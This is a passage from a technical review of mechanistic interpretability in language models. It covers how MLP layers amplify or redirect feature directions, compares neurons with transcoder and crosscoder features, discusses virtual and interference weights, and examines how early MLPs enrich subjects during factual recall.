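Nobody has yet shown that MLPs produce the preference for features over mixtures. In Gemma-2-9B, an activation perturbed after layer 2 passes through almost the whole model before it is measured near the end, and the attention, MLP and normalisation steps in each layer could all contribute to the exponent. Finlayson and colleagues attribute error correction mainly to MLPs, citing their own observations and those of Shinkle and Heimersheim. In some experiments they also removed all the context except a marker at the start of the text, which limits the effect of attention but doesn't eliminate it.

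The freezing method from the plateau experiments could test this. One would hold every attention output at its value from the unperturbed run and measure the exponent again for contrastive and random-difference pairs. If the gap between the two kinds of pair remains, the preference can appear without attention responding to the perturbation. Repeating the measurement in the LayerNorm-free models could then show whether normalisation is needed.

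Freezing the MLPs instead would be less informative. Much of a transformer's nonlinearity is in its MLPs, and the closer a network is to linear, the closer its response is to quadratic. An exponent near 2 would show that attention can't produce the effect alone, but we would expect that result whatever the MLPs do to features. Freezing the MLPs in a few layers at a time would be more informative because it could show which layers contribute most.

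Even then, the exponent wouldn't show whether an MLP amplifies "French" or redirects it, because the test measures how far the late layer's activations move but not in which direction. Finding out would require measuring each MLP's local gain along "French", "past tense" and their mixture, together with the output it produces in response. The choice of prompts would also matter. The existing test can't show selective amplification because it uses generic web text, chosen without regard to the concept being tested.

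## Neurons or learned sparse features as the units of analysis

An MLP layer's effect on a direction such as "French" is a sum over thousands of neurons, and listing every neuron's contribution doesn't explain much. Researchers would like to describe the layer with fewer active parts, each with a function people can understand. These parts could be the neurons themselves or features learned by a second network trained to imitate the layer. The choice matters because the same layer can seem to amplify a direction strongly in one description and weakly in the other.

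### Reading amplification from a transcoder

A transcoder is a wide network that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input while keeping most of its features switched off. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

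where $x$ is the input to the MLP. Feature $i$ has an encoder $e_i$ (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines how active the feature is, and a decoder $d_i$ (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which the transcoder multiplies by that activation and adds to its output. Training minimises

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i,$$

so the transcoder has to match the layer while paying a price for every active feature. An SAE describes what the stream contains at one point, while a transcoder describes what a layer adds.

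Transcoder features seem to be about as easy to interpret as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues looked at 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which kind each feature was. They found an interpretable pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features.

If the transcoder is accurate, the MLP changes the component along $v$ by about

$$v \cdot h' - v \cdot h \approx v \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\,(v \cdot d_i).$$

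Only active features contribute to the sum, and there may be about 50 of them instead of 10,000 neurons. Each feature works like an ungated ReLU neuron, with $e_i$ as its reading weights and $d_i$ as its output weight. Leaving out the rescaling step, as before, the local gain along $v$ is

$$1 + \sum_{i\ \text{active}} (v \cdot d_i)(e_i \cdot v).$$

A feature amplifies its input direction if its encoder $e_i$ and decoder $d_i$ have a positive cosine, and dampens it if the cosine is negative. For example, if both vectors have length 1 and their cosine is 0.6, the active feature raises the gain along $e_i$ from 1 to 1.6.

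There don't seem to be any published encoder–decoder cosines for transcoders, so nobody can say from the weights how common self-amplifying features are. For SAEs, *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives a mean cosine of about 0.8 on Gemma-2-9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers, and much lower values on Llama-3.1-8B. These cosines don't measure amplification, because SAEs are trained only to reconstruct their input. But they do show that the cosine can be well below 1 even with that training.

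A good detector for a feature doesn't have to point in the feature's direction. Suppose "French" lies along $(1, 0)$ and "Paris" overlaps with it, along $(0.6, 0.8)$. An encoder that responds to "French" but not to "Paris" has to be perpendicular to "Paris", so it must lie along $(0.8, -0.6)$, which has a cosine of only 0.8 with "French". *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) draws the same distinction for SAEs, where the encoder determines when a feature fires and the decoder represents the concept. A transcoder feature with a moderate cosine between its encoder and decoder could therefore be writing exactly the concept it detected. Checking this would require comparing its decoder with a separate estimate of the concept's direction in the residual stream.

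### Crosscoders: following a feature through the layers

Crosscoders provide such an estimate. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary research note, describe a network that reads several layers at once and reconstructs them all from one shared set of features:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W^l_{\text{enc}}\,a^l + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat a^{\,l} = W^l_{\text{dec}}\,f + b^l_{\text{dec}}.$$

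Here $a^l$ is the activation at layer $l$. Each feature has one activation shared by all layers but a separate decoder vector for each layer. The vector's length shows how strongly the feature appears in that layer, and its direction is the feature's direction in the layer's activation space.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream at every layer of an 18-layer model. Most features were strongest in one layer and faded before and after it, often gradually. Their directions were much more stable than expected by chance but still drifted substantially, even across layers where the feature stayed strong. One feature persisted through the whole model while its direction changed rapidly.

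A feature's decoder vector may grow or shrink across layers for reasons other than amplification or dampening. Lindsey and colleagues normalised each layer's activations separately before training. The residual stream usually gets longer with depth, so a feature that seems to fade may only be making up a smaller share of the stream. They also point out that gradual growth has several possible explanations. One layer might create a feature and the next amplify it, or several layers might each compute part of it. Attention could also cause some of the change.

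Another version of the crosscoder isolates the MLP. Its encoders read only the stream before the layer, while its decoders reconstruct both that stream and the MLP's output. Lindsey and colleagues compared the lengths of each feature's two decoder vectors and found three clear groups: features present only in the stream, only in the MLP's output, and in both. The MLP newly computes the output-only features, which often seemed more abstract than their inputs. One of them fired on words such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional", and each of its strongest inputs fired on a single such word.

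The features present in both places are the most relevant to amplification, because the angle between their two decoder directions shows whether the MLP strengthens, weakens or redirects them. Lindsey and colleagues found that the two directions were positively correlated on average, but the correlation was weak and varied widely. They conclude that MLPs seem to relay many features "along a different axis". This suggests that the MLP typically amplifies a shared feature only slightly and mostly redirects it.

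However, crosscoders learn from which features occur together. If an MLP writes "French" whenever it detects Paris, and most texts about Paris already contain "French", the crosscoder may treat "French" as one feature that the layer passes on, even though the layer never responded to it. The pattern also doesn't show that the layer is selective, because a purely linear layer could produce it too.

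### A single reading direction for gated neurons

To compare neurons with transcoder features, one needs a single reading vector for each neuron, but a gated neuron has two. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, derive one from the neuron's behaviour at high activations. When the gate reading $g$ is large, Swish is close to $g$, so the activation is about $g$ times the input reading $i$. A small change to the input then affects the activation most along the gradient

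$$i\,w_{\text{gate}} + g\,w_{\text{in}}.$$

If the two readings, $i$ and $g$, are positive and about equally large, the gradient points along $w_{\text{in}} + w_{\text{gate}}$. If $i$ is negative and about as large as $g$ in magnitude, the gradient points along $w_{\text{in}} - w_{\text{gate}}$. These two directions are the neuron's effective encoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each neuron as two units, one that adds $w_{\text{out}}$ when the activation is positive and one that subtracts it when the activation is negative. In 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B, the average gradient at high activations roughly matched the predicted direction.

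The effective encoder can make the same neuron look less like an amplifier. Take a neuron whose two reading vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular. If $w_{\text{out}}$ has a cosine of 0.6 with $w_{\text{in}}$ and 0 with $w_{\text{gate}}$, its cosine with the effective encoder is

$$\frac{0.6 + 0}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.42.$$

The neuron counts as an enrichment neuron by one measure but not the other under the cutoff of 0.5 that Gerstner and Schütze used for their input–output classes. Neither number is uniquely right. The exact gradient gives a cosine of 0.51 for a gate reading of 2 and an input reading of 1, as in the worked example for gated neurons.

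The neuron contributes equally to the gain along both directions, despite the lower cosine for the effective encoder. Suppose both readings equal a large number $r$. A small nudge along $w_{\text{in}}$ changes the activation by $r$ times the size of the nudge, which adds $0.6\,r$ times the nudge along $w_{\text{in}}$. A nudge along the effective encoder moves both readings, so it changes the activation by $1.41\,r$ times its size. Multiplying by the cosine of 0.42 gives $0.6\,r$ again.

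In other neurons, the effective encoders show a dependence on the sign of the activation that can't be seen from $w_{\text{in}}$ alone. If $w_{\text{out}}$ has a cosine of 0.6 with both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{gate}}$, its cosine is 0.85 with $w_{\text{in}} + w_{\text{gate}}$ and 0 with $w_{\text{in}} - w_{\text{gate}}$. The neuron strongly amplifies its effective reading direction when the activation is positive and only redirects when it is negative.

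The approximation does not cover neurons with a closed gate. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that negative gate readings are uncommon in most neurons, but the "again" neuron's only easily interpretable behaviour occurred when its gate reading was negative.

### The case for neurons

Researchers turned to learned features because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether this makes neurons unsuitable for explaining a model's behaviour. They looked for the smallest set of neurons that accounts for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars".

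To test a set of neurons, Arora and colleagues replaced the activations of all the other neurons with their averages over the dataset and measured how much of the preference remained. They also replaced only the activations in the set and checked that the preference disappeared. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. The model has 458,752 MLP neurons, and the count of 200 treats the same neuron at two token positions as two neurons, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller. Circuits made of SAE features were no sparser at the same accuracy.

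Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they treated the coordinates of the MLP's output vector as the "neurons", although the layer has already mixed its neurons together at that point. Circuits built from the neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from the output coordinates. The nonlinear function acts on each activation separately, which creates a pressure during training for useful quantities to align with individual neurons, but not with output coordinates.

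RelP, a better method for ranking neurons, closed the rest of the gap. It multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between two prompts by a gradient of the output. It computes this gradient while holding the attention weights, the normalisation scale and the sigmoid factor inside Swish fixed, which makes the calculation linear and reduces it to one backward pass through the model. Arora and colleagues used these approximations only to choose the neurons and ran the final tests on the original model.

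Their result shows that a few neurons carry the difference between singular and plural in simple template sentences, but not that these neurons do nothing else. Replacing the other neurons with their averages keeps whatever they contribute to every sentence, so the 200 neurons couldn't produce the behaviour on their own.

### Many transcoder features are copies of neurons

Neurons and learned sparse features overlap more than researchers had assumed. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions are both close to those of a single neuron. They generally require a cosine above 0.6 or 0.7 for both, using the effective encoder in place of the neuron's two reading vectors. They examined 13 open-source transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

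In most of them, the neuron features form a distinct cluster. The table gives the share of neuron features, using a cutoff of 0.6, in four Gemma 3 transcoders with about 262,000 features each. Each transcoder is from two-thirds of the way through its model.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Share of the transcoder's features | Share of feature activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 5.9% | 57.9% |
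| Gemma 3 4B | 10,240 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15,360 | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Neuron features are a minority but fire on average more than ten times as often as other features, so they make up most of the activity. Their share of the features grows with model size, but this may be because larger models have more neurons to copy while the width of these transcoders stays the same, so it doesn't necessarily mean that larger models have cleaner neurons. In Qwen 3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, neuron features accounted for 47% to 58% of activations.

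A neuron feature behaves much like its neuron with a higher threshold. The neuron's activation predicts very well whether the feature fires, but in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical feature fires only about a third as often as its neuron.

### Are the remaining features real?

Features that don't match a neuron could be the most valuable part of a transcoder, because they might represent concepts that the model spreads over many neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this by training pairs of transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, with different random starting weights. A feature that reflects something in the model should appear in both transcoders.

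With 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in the other transcoder, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, 22,000 had a match, and 10,500 of those were neuron features. Thirty times as many features produced only about twice as many stable ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that 22,000 is close to 20,480, the number of neurons in the layer if each is counted once for each sign. But about half of the stable features in the largest transcoder are not neuron features, which suggests some repeatable structure beyond single neurons.

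The high shares in the table may not generalize. In the same experiment's transcoders, neuron features accounted for only 13% to 25% of activations, compared with 63.8% in the Gemma Scope transcoder for the same layer. The cutoff may explain part of this difference, but Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that the share also depends on the transcoder's architecture.

Another test compares the transcoder's derivatives with the MLP's. The transcoder's matrix of derivatives is the sum of $d_i e_i^\top$ over its active features. Shabalin and Piotrowski flattened this matrix and the MLP's own matrix $J$ into vectors and took the cosine between them. The cosine was about 0.3 in Gemma 3 4B. The neuron features alone gave the same value, while the other features gave only about 0.05. In the late layers of several Gemma models, using an equal number of the most active neurons instead of the transcoder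 gave a cosine 0.1 to 0.2 higher.

A transcoder can mismeasure amplification because it is trained to match the MLP's outputs, not its derivatives, and the local gain $1 + v^\top J v$ depends on the MLP's Jacobian $J$. If "Paris" and "French" nearly always occur together in the training text, a transcoder can predict the output equally well from either one, even if the MLP responds only to "Paris". It could then show a large gain along "French", a direction the MLP doesn't amplify.

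Some of the mismatch is unavoidable, because about 50 active features can't reproduce a matrix built from 10,240 neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski calculated the best possible score with that many components, and the neurons achieved most of that score. A transcoder with a low overall score could still be accurate along the few directions of interest.

The evidence from starting weights is more mixed. In TopK transcoders, which keep only the $k$ most active features, the features that didn't match neurons stayed fairly close to their random starting directions (median cosine 0.48), while those that did match had turned almost completely away from theirs. In JumpReLU transcoders, which give each feature its own threshold, most of the features still in use had turned substantially whether or not they matched a neuron.

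A transcoder's starting weights can also determine how many of its features align with neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized the encoders to the neurons' directions, the share of features whose encoder had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, with little loss of accuracy. The same layer therefore has several almost equally accurate descriptions, and accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which one the model uses.

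Arithmetic provides some causal evidence. Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski later found features matching these neurons in three transcoders. Removing those features' contributions cut the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Weaker features that wrote to the same subspace had no strong effect.

### Accurate outputs or accurate predictions

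Transcoders reconstruct an MLP's output better than a small set of neurons does. But an error in the output matters only if it changes the model's predictions, so Shabalin and Piotrowski measured both the unexplained variance of the output and the KL divergence, which measures how far the new next-token probabilities are from the original ones.

Keeping only the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B gave poor reconstructions and poor predictions. The unexplained variance was above 100%, so a constant guess would have been more accurate. After a single matrix was trained to correct the pruned output, the neurons gave more accurate predictions than transcoders in every model tested, although their reconstructions remained much worse. Further corrections improved the reconstructions but not the predictions, so part of what transcoders capture seems to make little difference to the model's behaviour.

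The comparison is not quite even, because the correction was trained partly to match the original model's predictions, and the transcoders apparently received no such tuning. The correction also changes each neuron's output from $w_{\text{out}}$ to $W w_{\text{out}}$, where $W$ is the trained matrix, so the cosines of the original weights no longer describe the neuron. The experiment therefore shows that the most active neurons contain enough information to predict well, but not whether their original outputs are enough.

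With 10 to 100 units active per token, the Gemma Scope transcoders did better than neurons on a different measure, which scores how much of a prediction an attribution graph explains. An attribution graph maps how active units influence each other on one prompt.

### Where learned features do better

Transcoders have a clear advantage over neurons for specific, rare concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "public health", in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. For each phrase, they chose the single neuron and the single transcoder feature that best separated texts with the phrase from similar texts without it. The text that activated the chosen unit most strongly contained the phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder features and for none of the neurons.

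The neurons still separated the two sets of texts quite well. But a neuron can be slightly more active on "public health" than on other phrases containing "health", and most active on something else, so a good detection score doesn't show that the neuron represents the phrase. Neurons also scored at least as well as transcoders on 113 broader classification tasks, covering topics such as sentiment, language and code, but those scores don't show that the neurons represent what they detect either.

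Not every transcoder has this advantage. In Qwen 3 4B, the match rate was 21.7% for a transcoder trained with a nested objective and 2.6% for an ordinary one. The nested objective requires smaller subsets of the transcoder's features to reconstruct the output too. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the gap mainly to the training method.

Neurons are also weaker units of analysis in early layers. In Gemma 3 4B, the share of activations from neuron features is near zero in the early layers and passes 50% around the middle. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may respond to a wider mix of concepts. If so, the weights are hardest to interpret in the layers where Gerstner and Schütze found most of their enrichment neurons. A neuron there may clearly amplify the direction it reads, but that direction may not be meaningful.

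Neurons are also harder to interpret when they are only moderately active. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 saw ten text excerpts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, and had to match a new excerpt to the right unit. Neurons and transcoder features scored about equally when all the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but neurons' scores fell noticeably more when the excerpts came from the whole range. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's weaker activations formed several groups, each of which made sense by itself. This matters for amplification because, if weak activations on unrelated concepts are common, they could account for much of what a neuron adds to the residual stream.

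In one small example of a transcoder separating such groups, Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in layer 22 become active, and each also responds to other things. The transcoder has features that combine two to four neurons and respond specifically to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that recombining neurons can reveal concepts that no single neuron represents.

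### Groups of neurons

It's possible to look for such combinations directly, without training a transcoder. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, recorded the activations of a layer's neurons on many tokens. They arranged these in a matrix $A$, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximated it as

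$$A \approx ZY.$$

Each column of $Z$ describes a group of neurons, with a weight for each member and zeros for most of the others. The entries of $Y$, which cannot be negative, show how strongly each group is active on each token. If neuron $j$ has weight $z_j$ in a group and output weight $o_j$, the group as a whole writes

$$\sum_j z_j\, o_j.$$

Shafran and colleagues tested whether these groups affect model behaviour by amplifying them in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B while the models continued the text "I think that". GPT-4o-mini rated how well the continuations expressed the intended concept and how fluent they were. The groups did better than SAE features in every layer tested, and often matched or beat directions computed from labelled examples.

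The groups for related concepts share some neurons. In GPT-2, the seven groups for the days of the week shared a core of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. Amplifying the core in GPT-2 Large raised the logits of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to Wednesday raised "Wednesday" by 2.5 and lowered the other days by 2.7 to 4.3. Most of the other days followed the same pattern, but amplifying Saturday's neurons also raised "Sunday" slightly, and amplifying Tuesday's neurons raised "Tuesday" by only 0.5 while lowering "Monday" by 3.3.

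So one set of neurons can strengthen a broad concept while another narrows it down, mostly by weakening the alternatives. Studying any single neuron specific to Wednesday would not reveal this. Because Shafran and colleagues switched the neurons on by hand, the experiment shows what the groups write but not when the model uses them.

The factorisation also gives a direction that each group writes but no encoder direction that it reads, so amplification can't be judged from the cosine between the two. One could combine the effective encoders of the group's neurons, but each neuron has its own gate, so the combined vector would describe the group only when all the gates are open. Shafran and colleagues tested at most 400 groups per layer and caution that different starting points may lead to different factorisations.

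### Weights between features

The same questions arise when one unit affects another in a later layer. If feature $i$ in an early layer has activation $z_i$, it contributes

$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to the reading of feature $j$ in a later layer, as Dunefsky and colleagues show. The activation depends on the text, but the inner product depends only on the weights. It is the virtual weight from $i$ to $j$. For example, with a virtual weight of 0.3, an activation of 2 adds 0.6 to the later reading.

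Virtual weights are useful because they describe a connection on every possible text. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied an encoder with all the token embeddings and found a feature in GPT-2 Small whose strongest inputs were word endings such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski". They inferred, without looking at any example text, that the feature probably responds to Eastern European surnames.

But the later encoder usually overlaps slightly with many decoders, including those of unrelated features, so virtual weights contain interference, just as feature readings do. Interference weights are virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

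Turner, Wu and Batson looked for interference weights in a small language model and described the work in a Transformer Circuits Thread essay. They trained a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and no normalisation. They then replaced its MLP with a transcoder and calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and logits. The model had 2.9 million parameters and about 331 million virtual weights.

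One of their examples is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight leading directly from "IN" to the logits promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight has an effect, it makes the prediction worse. Training doesn't remove it because the vectors for 4,096 tokens have to share 256 dimensions, so promoting the right continuations of "IN" can also promote tokens whose vectors overlap with theirs.

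### Effectiveness and helpfulness

To tell such weights from useful ones, Turner and colleagues measured two properties. Effectiveness is the size of a weight's effect on the output probabilities. It is the average over the training text of

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_p(a),$$

where $a$ lists what the weight adds to each logit and the variance uses the model's probabilities $p$. Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when they remove the weight, so it is negative for a harmful weight.

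If a weight affects a single token with probability $p$ and adds $a$ to its logit, the expression becomes $\tfrac12 a^2 p(1-p)$. Adding 3 to the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million gives an effectiveness of about 0.0000045. Adding 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.2 gives 0.08, about 18,000 times as much. A large weight can therefore be almost ineffective if other parts of the model have already made its target token very unlikely.

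This happens to "utions", whose effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second, and all the top tokens were plausible continuations in capital letters.

Overall, a weight's size was a poor guide to whether it helped, harmed or did nothing. A feature that responds mainly to the ends of French and other European words had its largest weights on tokens in Arabic script. But a feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights were helpful.

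Effectiveness doesn't fully separate helpful weights from harmful ones either. Among the most effective weights, helpful ones outnumbered harmful ones by at least ten to one, but at moderate effectiveness the two were mixed together.

Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of prediction loss), compared with a training loss of about 3.3. Removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. Tens of millions of weights still remained, even though the model was tiny, and nearly half of the weights in a random sample were helpful on average. Interference therefore explains why many weights look confusing, but removing it does not leave a list of weights short enough for people to read. Turner and colleagues suspect that better units would help more than better filtering of the weights.

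### What a large weight shows about real text

A large virtual weight from "Paris" to "French" means that an active "Paris" feature would directly raise the reading of "French" by a known amount. This matters only in text where both features are relevant at the same time, which may never happen. Turner and colleagues recall that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights connect features that were never active together across millions of tokens. Their own model has only one MLP layer, so they can't use it to tell how common harmful weights between MLP layers are.

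Other paths can also cancel the effect of a large weight. One feature in the one-layer transformer fired on line breaks in computer code, and its largest positive weights came from token positions. But the position signal that arrived through attention almost exactly offset the direct one, so their total was nearly constant. The feature detected line breaks mainly because attention carried information that the text was code, while strong negative weights stopped it from firing on spaces.

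A small weight doesn't rule out an effect. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that two features can each have a low cosine with a third and still activate it together, because their contributions add up and the total may cross the threshold even if neither would alone.

When a feature amplifies its own encoder direction, the source and target always occur together, because the feature fires only when the stream already has a large enough component along that direction. As with single neurons, though, a positive cosine measures one feature's contribution rather than the gain of the whole layer, and later layers may not use the result.

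Even the sum over all active features gives only the transcoder's gain. Finding out whether the layer itself amplifies "French" in French text requires applying the nudge test to the original MLP.

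## Interventions on semantic directions: recalled facts and toxicity

Researchers more often change or remove an MLP's output than perturb its input. They then measure the effect on a semantic direction, or on the behaviour tied to it. Experiments of this kind on factual recall and toxic language show that MLPs clearly affect the relevant directions. It is less clear whether MLPs affect these directions differently from others, or whether they amplify anything already in their input.

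### How early MLP layers enrich a subject

After "Beats Music is owned by", a language model should predict "Apple". In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how two older models, a 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, make such predictions. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly.

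They suspected that the model gathers facts about the subject at the subject's last token, which is "Music" here. To test this, they defined a measure called the attributes rate:

1. Collect Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject and list their tokens, leaving out common words and very short tokens. For GPT-2, the average list has 1,154 tokens.
2. Apply the logit lens to the residual stream at the subject's last token and take the 50 highest-scoring tokens.
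3. Calculate what share of the 50 are on the list.

For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, the top tokens at layer 25 of GPT-2 include "Jr", "Sr" and "era". By layer 35, they include "Hockey", "NHL" and "Rangers". On average, the attributes rate at the last subject token rises through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with about 2% for fifty tokens drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary.

Geva and colleagues then set the MLP outputs at that token to zero in ten consecutive layers and measured the attributes rate at layer 40. Zeroing the early MLP outputs cut the rate by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs in the same way cut it by less than 30%. They concluded that early MLPs are the main source of what they call subject enrichment.

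In subject enrichment, the residual stream gains facts about the subject. A layer that reads "Messier" and writes "hockey" contributes to this by redirecting. The term is easy to confuse with Gerstner and Schütze's enrichment neurons, which write the same direction they read.

The knockout shows that the early MLPs are necessary for a high attributes rate, but it also gives later layers a stream unlike any in training. The top 50 tokens may therefore have filled with irrelevant tokens for reasons unrelated to factual recall. The attention knockout is only a partial control, because it may remove less from the stream. Geva and colleagues also identified the neurons that contributed most to the early MLP outputs. For Brett Hull, another hockey player, one of these is a neuron in layer 4 that promotes "Hockey", "NHL" and "ESPN". They picked such examples by hand and did not count how common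 they are.

Geva and colleagues compared the last subject token with other positions in the prompt, where the rate of matching tokens was much lower in the middle and upper layers. This shows where the facts are concentrated, but not how many of the tokens are specific to Messier rather than fitting any athlete. A test of selectivity would also score each subject's tokens against another subject's word list.

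The early MLPs can't select the fact that the prompt asks for, at least in prompts like the one about Beats Music. The words "is owned by" come after the subject, and the model processes each token without access to later ones, so at "Music" it has no way to favour the owner over the genre or the founding date.

The selection seems to happen later, and mostly in attention. In 68% of the prompts, at least one attention layer wrote an update at the last position whose top token was the model's answer, compared with 31% for MLP layers. When attention extracted the answer, the answer's average rank at the subject token was about 1,000, so attention promoted it over many other candidates. This step still depended on enrichment. When Geva and colleagues gave the attention layers an earlier, less enriched version of the subject, extraction fell by up to half.

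### Athletes and their sports

In the Google DeepMind study *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain, down to the level of neurons, how early MLPs recall a fact. They gave Pythia-2.8B prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. They included only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%.

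To read the sport from the stream, the team used an attention head in layer 16 that takes information from the last token of the name and promotes the right sport. Multiplying this head's weights by the unembedding vectors for the three sports gives one direction for each sport. These directions serve as a probe that needs no training data. Accuracy fell only from 100% to 98% when the probe replaced all the later computation. The probe also worked on earlier layers, reading the sport with about 90% accuracy by layer 6.

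They then removed other parts of the model to see which ones the probe depended on. Replacing the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages made little difference, and a probe reading the stream at layer 6 was still 85% accurate. For two-token names, they could also replace the first two layers with the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the last name. The remaining five MLP layers, 2 to 6, turned this sum into a representation from which the probe could read the athlete's sport, with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of athletes.

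This is stronger causal evidence than the knockout by Geva and colleagues, which shows that something breaks without the MLPs. Here, five MLP layers were enough to produce the sport from the name. The sport is hard to read from their input, and attention could not have supplied it along the way.

The layers have to combine the two names nonlinearly. Suppose $f$ is the reading along "basketball" and depends linearly on the sum of the name vectors. Then

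$$f(\text{Michael Jordan}) + f(\text{Tim Duncan}) = f(\text{Michael Duncan}) + f(\text{Tim Jordan}).$$

If both basketball players score 1, the two invented names must also score 2 in total, so at least one of them looks like a basketball player. To avoid this, the layers need something like an AND of "Michael" and "Jordan". The team describes the result as a lookup table with an entry for each known name. The model has little basis for working out the sport from a rule, so it has to memorise most entries separately.

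The model retrieves the athlete's sport whether or not the text is about sport. When the prompt contained only the athlete's name, the probe was only slightly less accurate. These layers therefore respond selectively to the person but hardly at all to whether the sport is relevant. Selective amplification would require the opposite, although retrieving the sport anyway makes sense because the model has no access to later words, which may make the sport relevant.

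### Why no single neuron or layer was enough

The simplest lookup table would give each athlete one neuron that computes the AND of the name tokens. Another version uses fewer neurons by having each one fire for several athletes. The correct facts then get the largest combined output because many of the active neurons boost them. Every neuron in this version reads the name tokens and writes the facts directly, so a single layer could perform the lookup. The team tested this version, and three of its predictions failed.

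- **The layers should work independently.** When the team blocked the direct path from one MLP layer to another, performance dropped significantly, especially for paths that start at layer 2. Later MLPs therefore use what earlier ones wrote.
- **The same neurons should matter for every fact about a person.** The team found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could recall and switched off each neuron in turn. How much a neuron mattered for one fact said very little about how much it mattered for another. The only moderate correlation was between two years, those of his NBA draft and an Olympic appearance.
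- **The neurons that write the sport should compute the AND themselves.** They mostly didn't.

For the third test, the team compared a neuron's average activation $E$ on four kinds of name:

$$E(\text{Michael Jordan}) - E(\text{Michael } \cdot) - E(\cdot \text{ Jordan}) + E(\cdot\ \cdot),$$

where a dot stands for any other name. A neuron that adds up separate responses to the two names scores 0. A perfect AND scores $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$. The score can be calculated before and after the neuron's own nonlinear function, to see how much that function contributes. For neurons with a direct effect on the sport, the median contribution was about 23% of the total. Most of the AND was already present in what they read.

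The team's other hypothesis was that early layers scramble each name into a nearly random code, unlike the codes of similar names, and later layers look up that code. If the early layers only scrambled names, a probe trained on those layers should do no better than chance. Instead, its accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. The early MLPs also wrote larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, which wouldn't happen if the scrambling ignored the training data. But the layers did break up the linear structure. By the team's measure, most MLP outputs were 60% to 70% of the way to having none left. A mixture of scrambling and lookup is therefore still possible, and the team found it very hard to prove or rule out.

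This seems at odds with the circuit for subject–verb agreement that Arora and colleagues found, in which about 200 neurons were enough. One possible explanation is that a rule about singular and plural covers every noun, so the same few neurons can work for all sentences, while knowing one athlete's sport helps little with the next. The five layers in the athlete study also have roughly 50,000 neurons in total, far more than the 1,500 facts studied, and they store much besides sports.

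### Writing a fact and amplifying it

An MLP somewhere in layers 2 to 6 has to redirect, writing "basketball" in response to "Michael" and "Jordan". Later layers could then amplify the "basketball" already in the residual stream. The probe's accuracy might rise gradually because each layer adds new evidence from the name or because it strengthens what earlier layers wrote.

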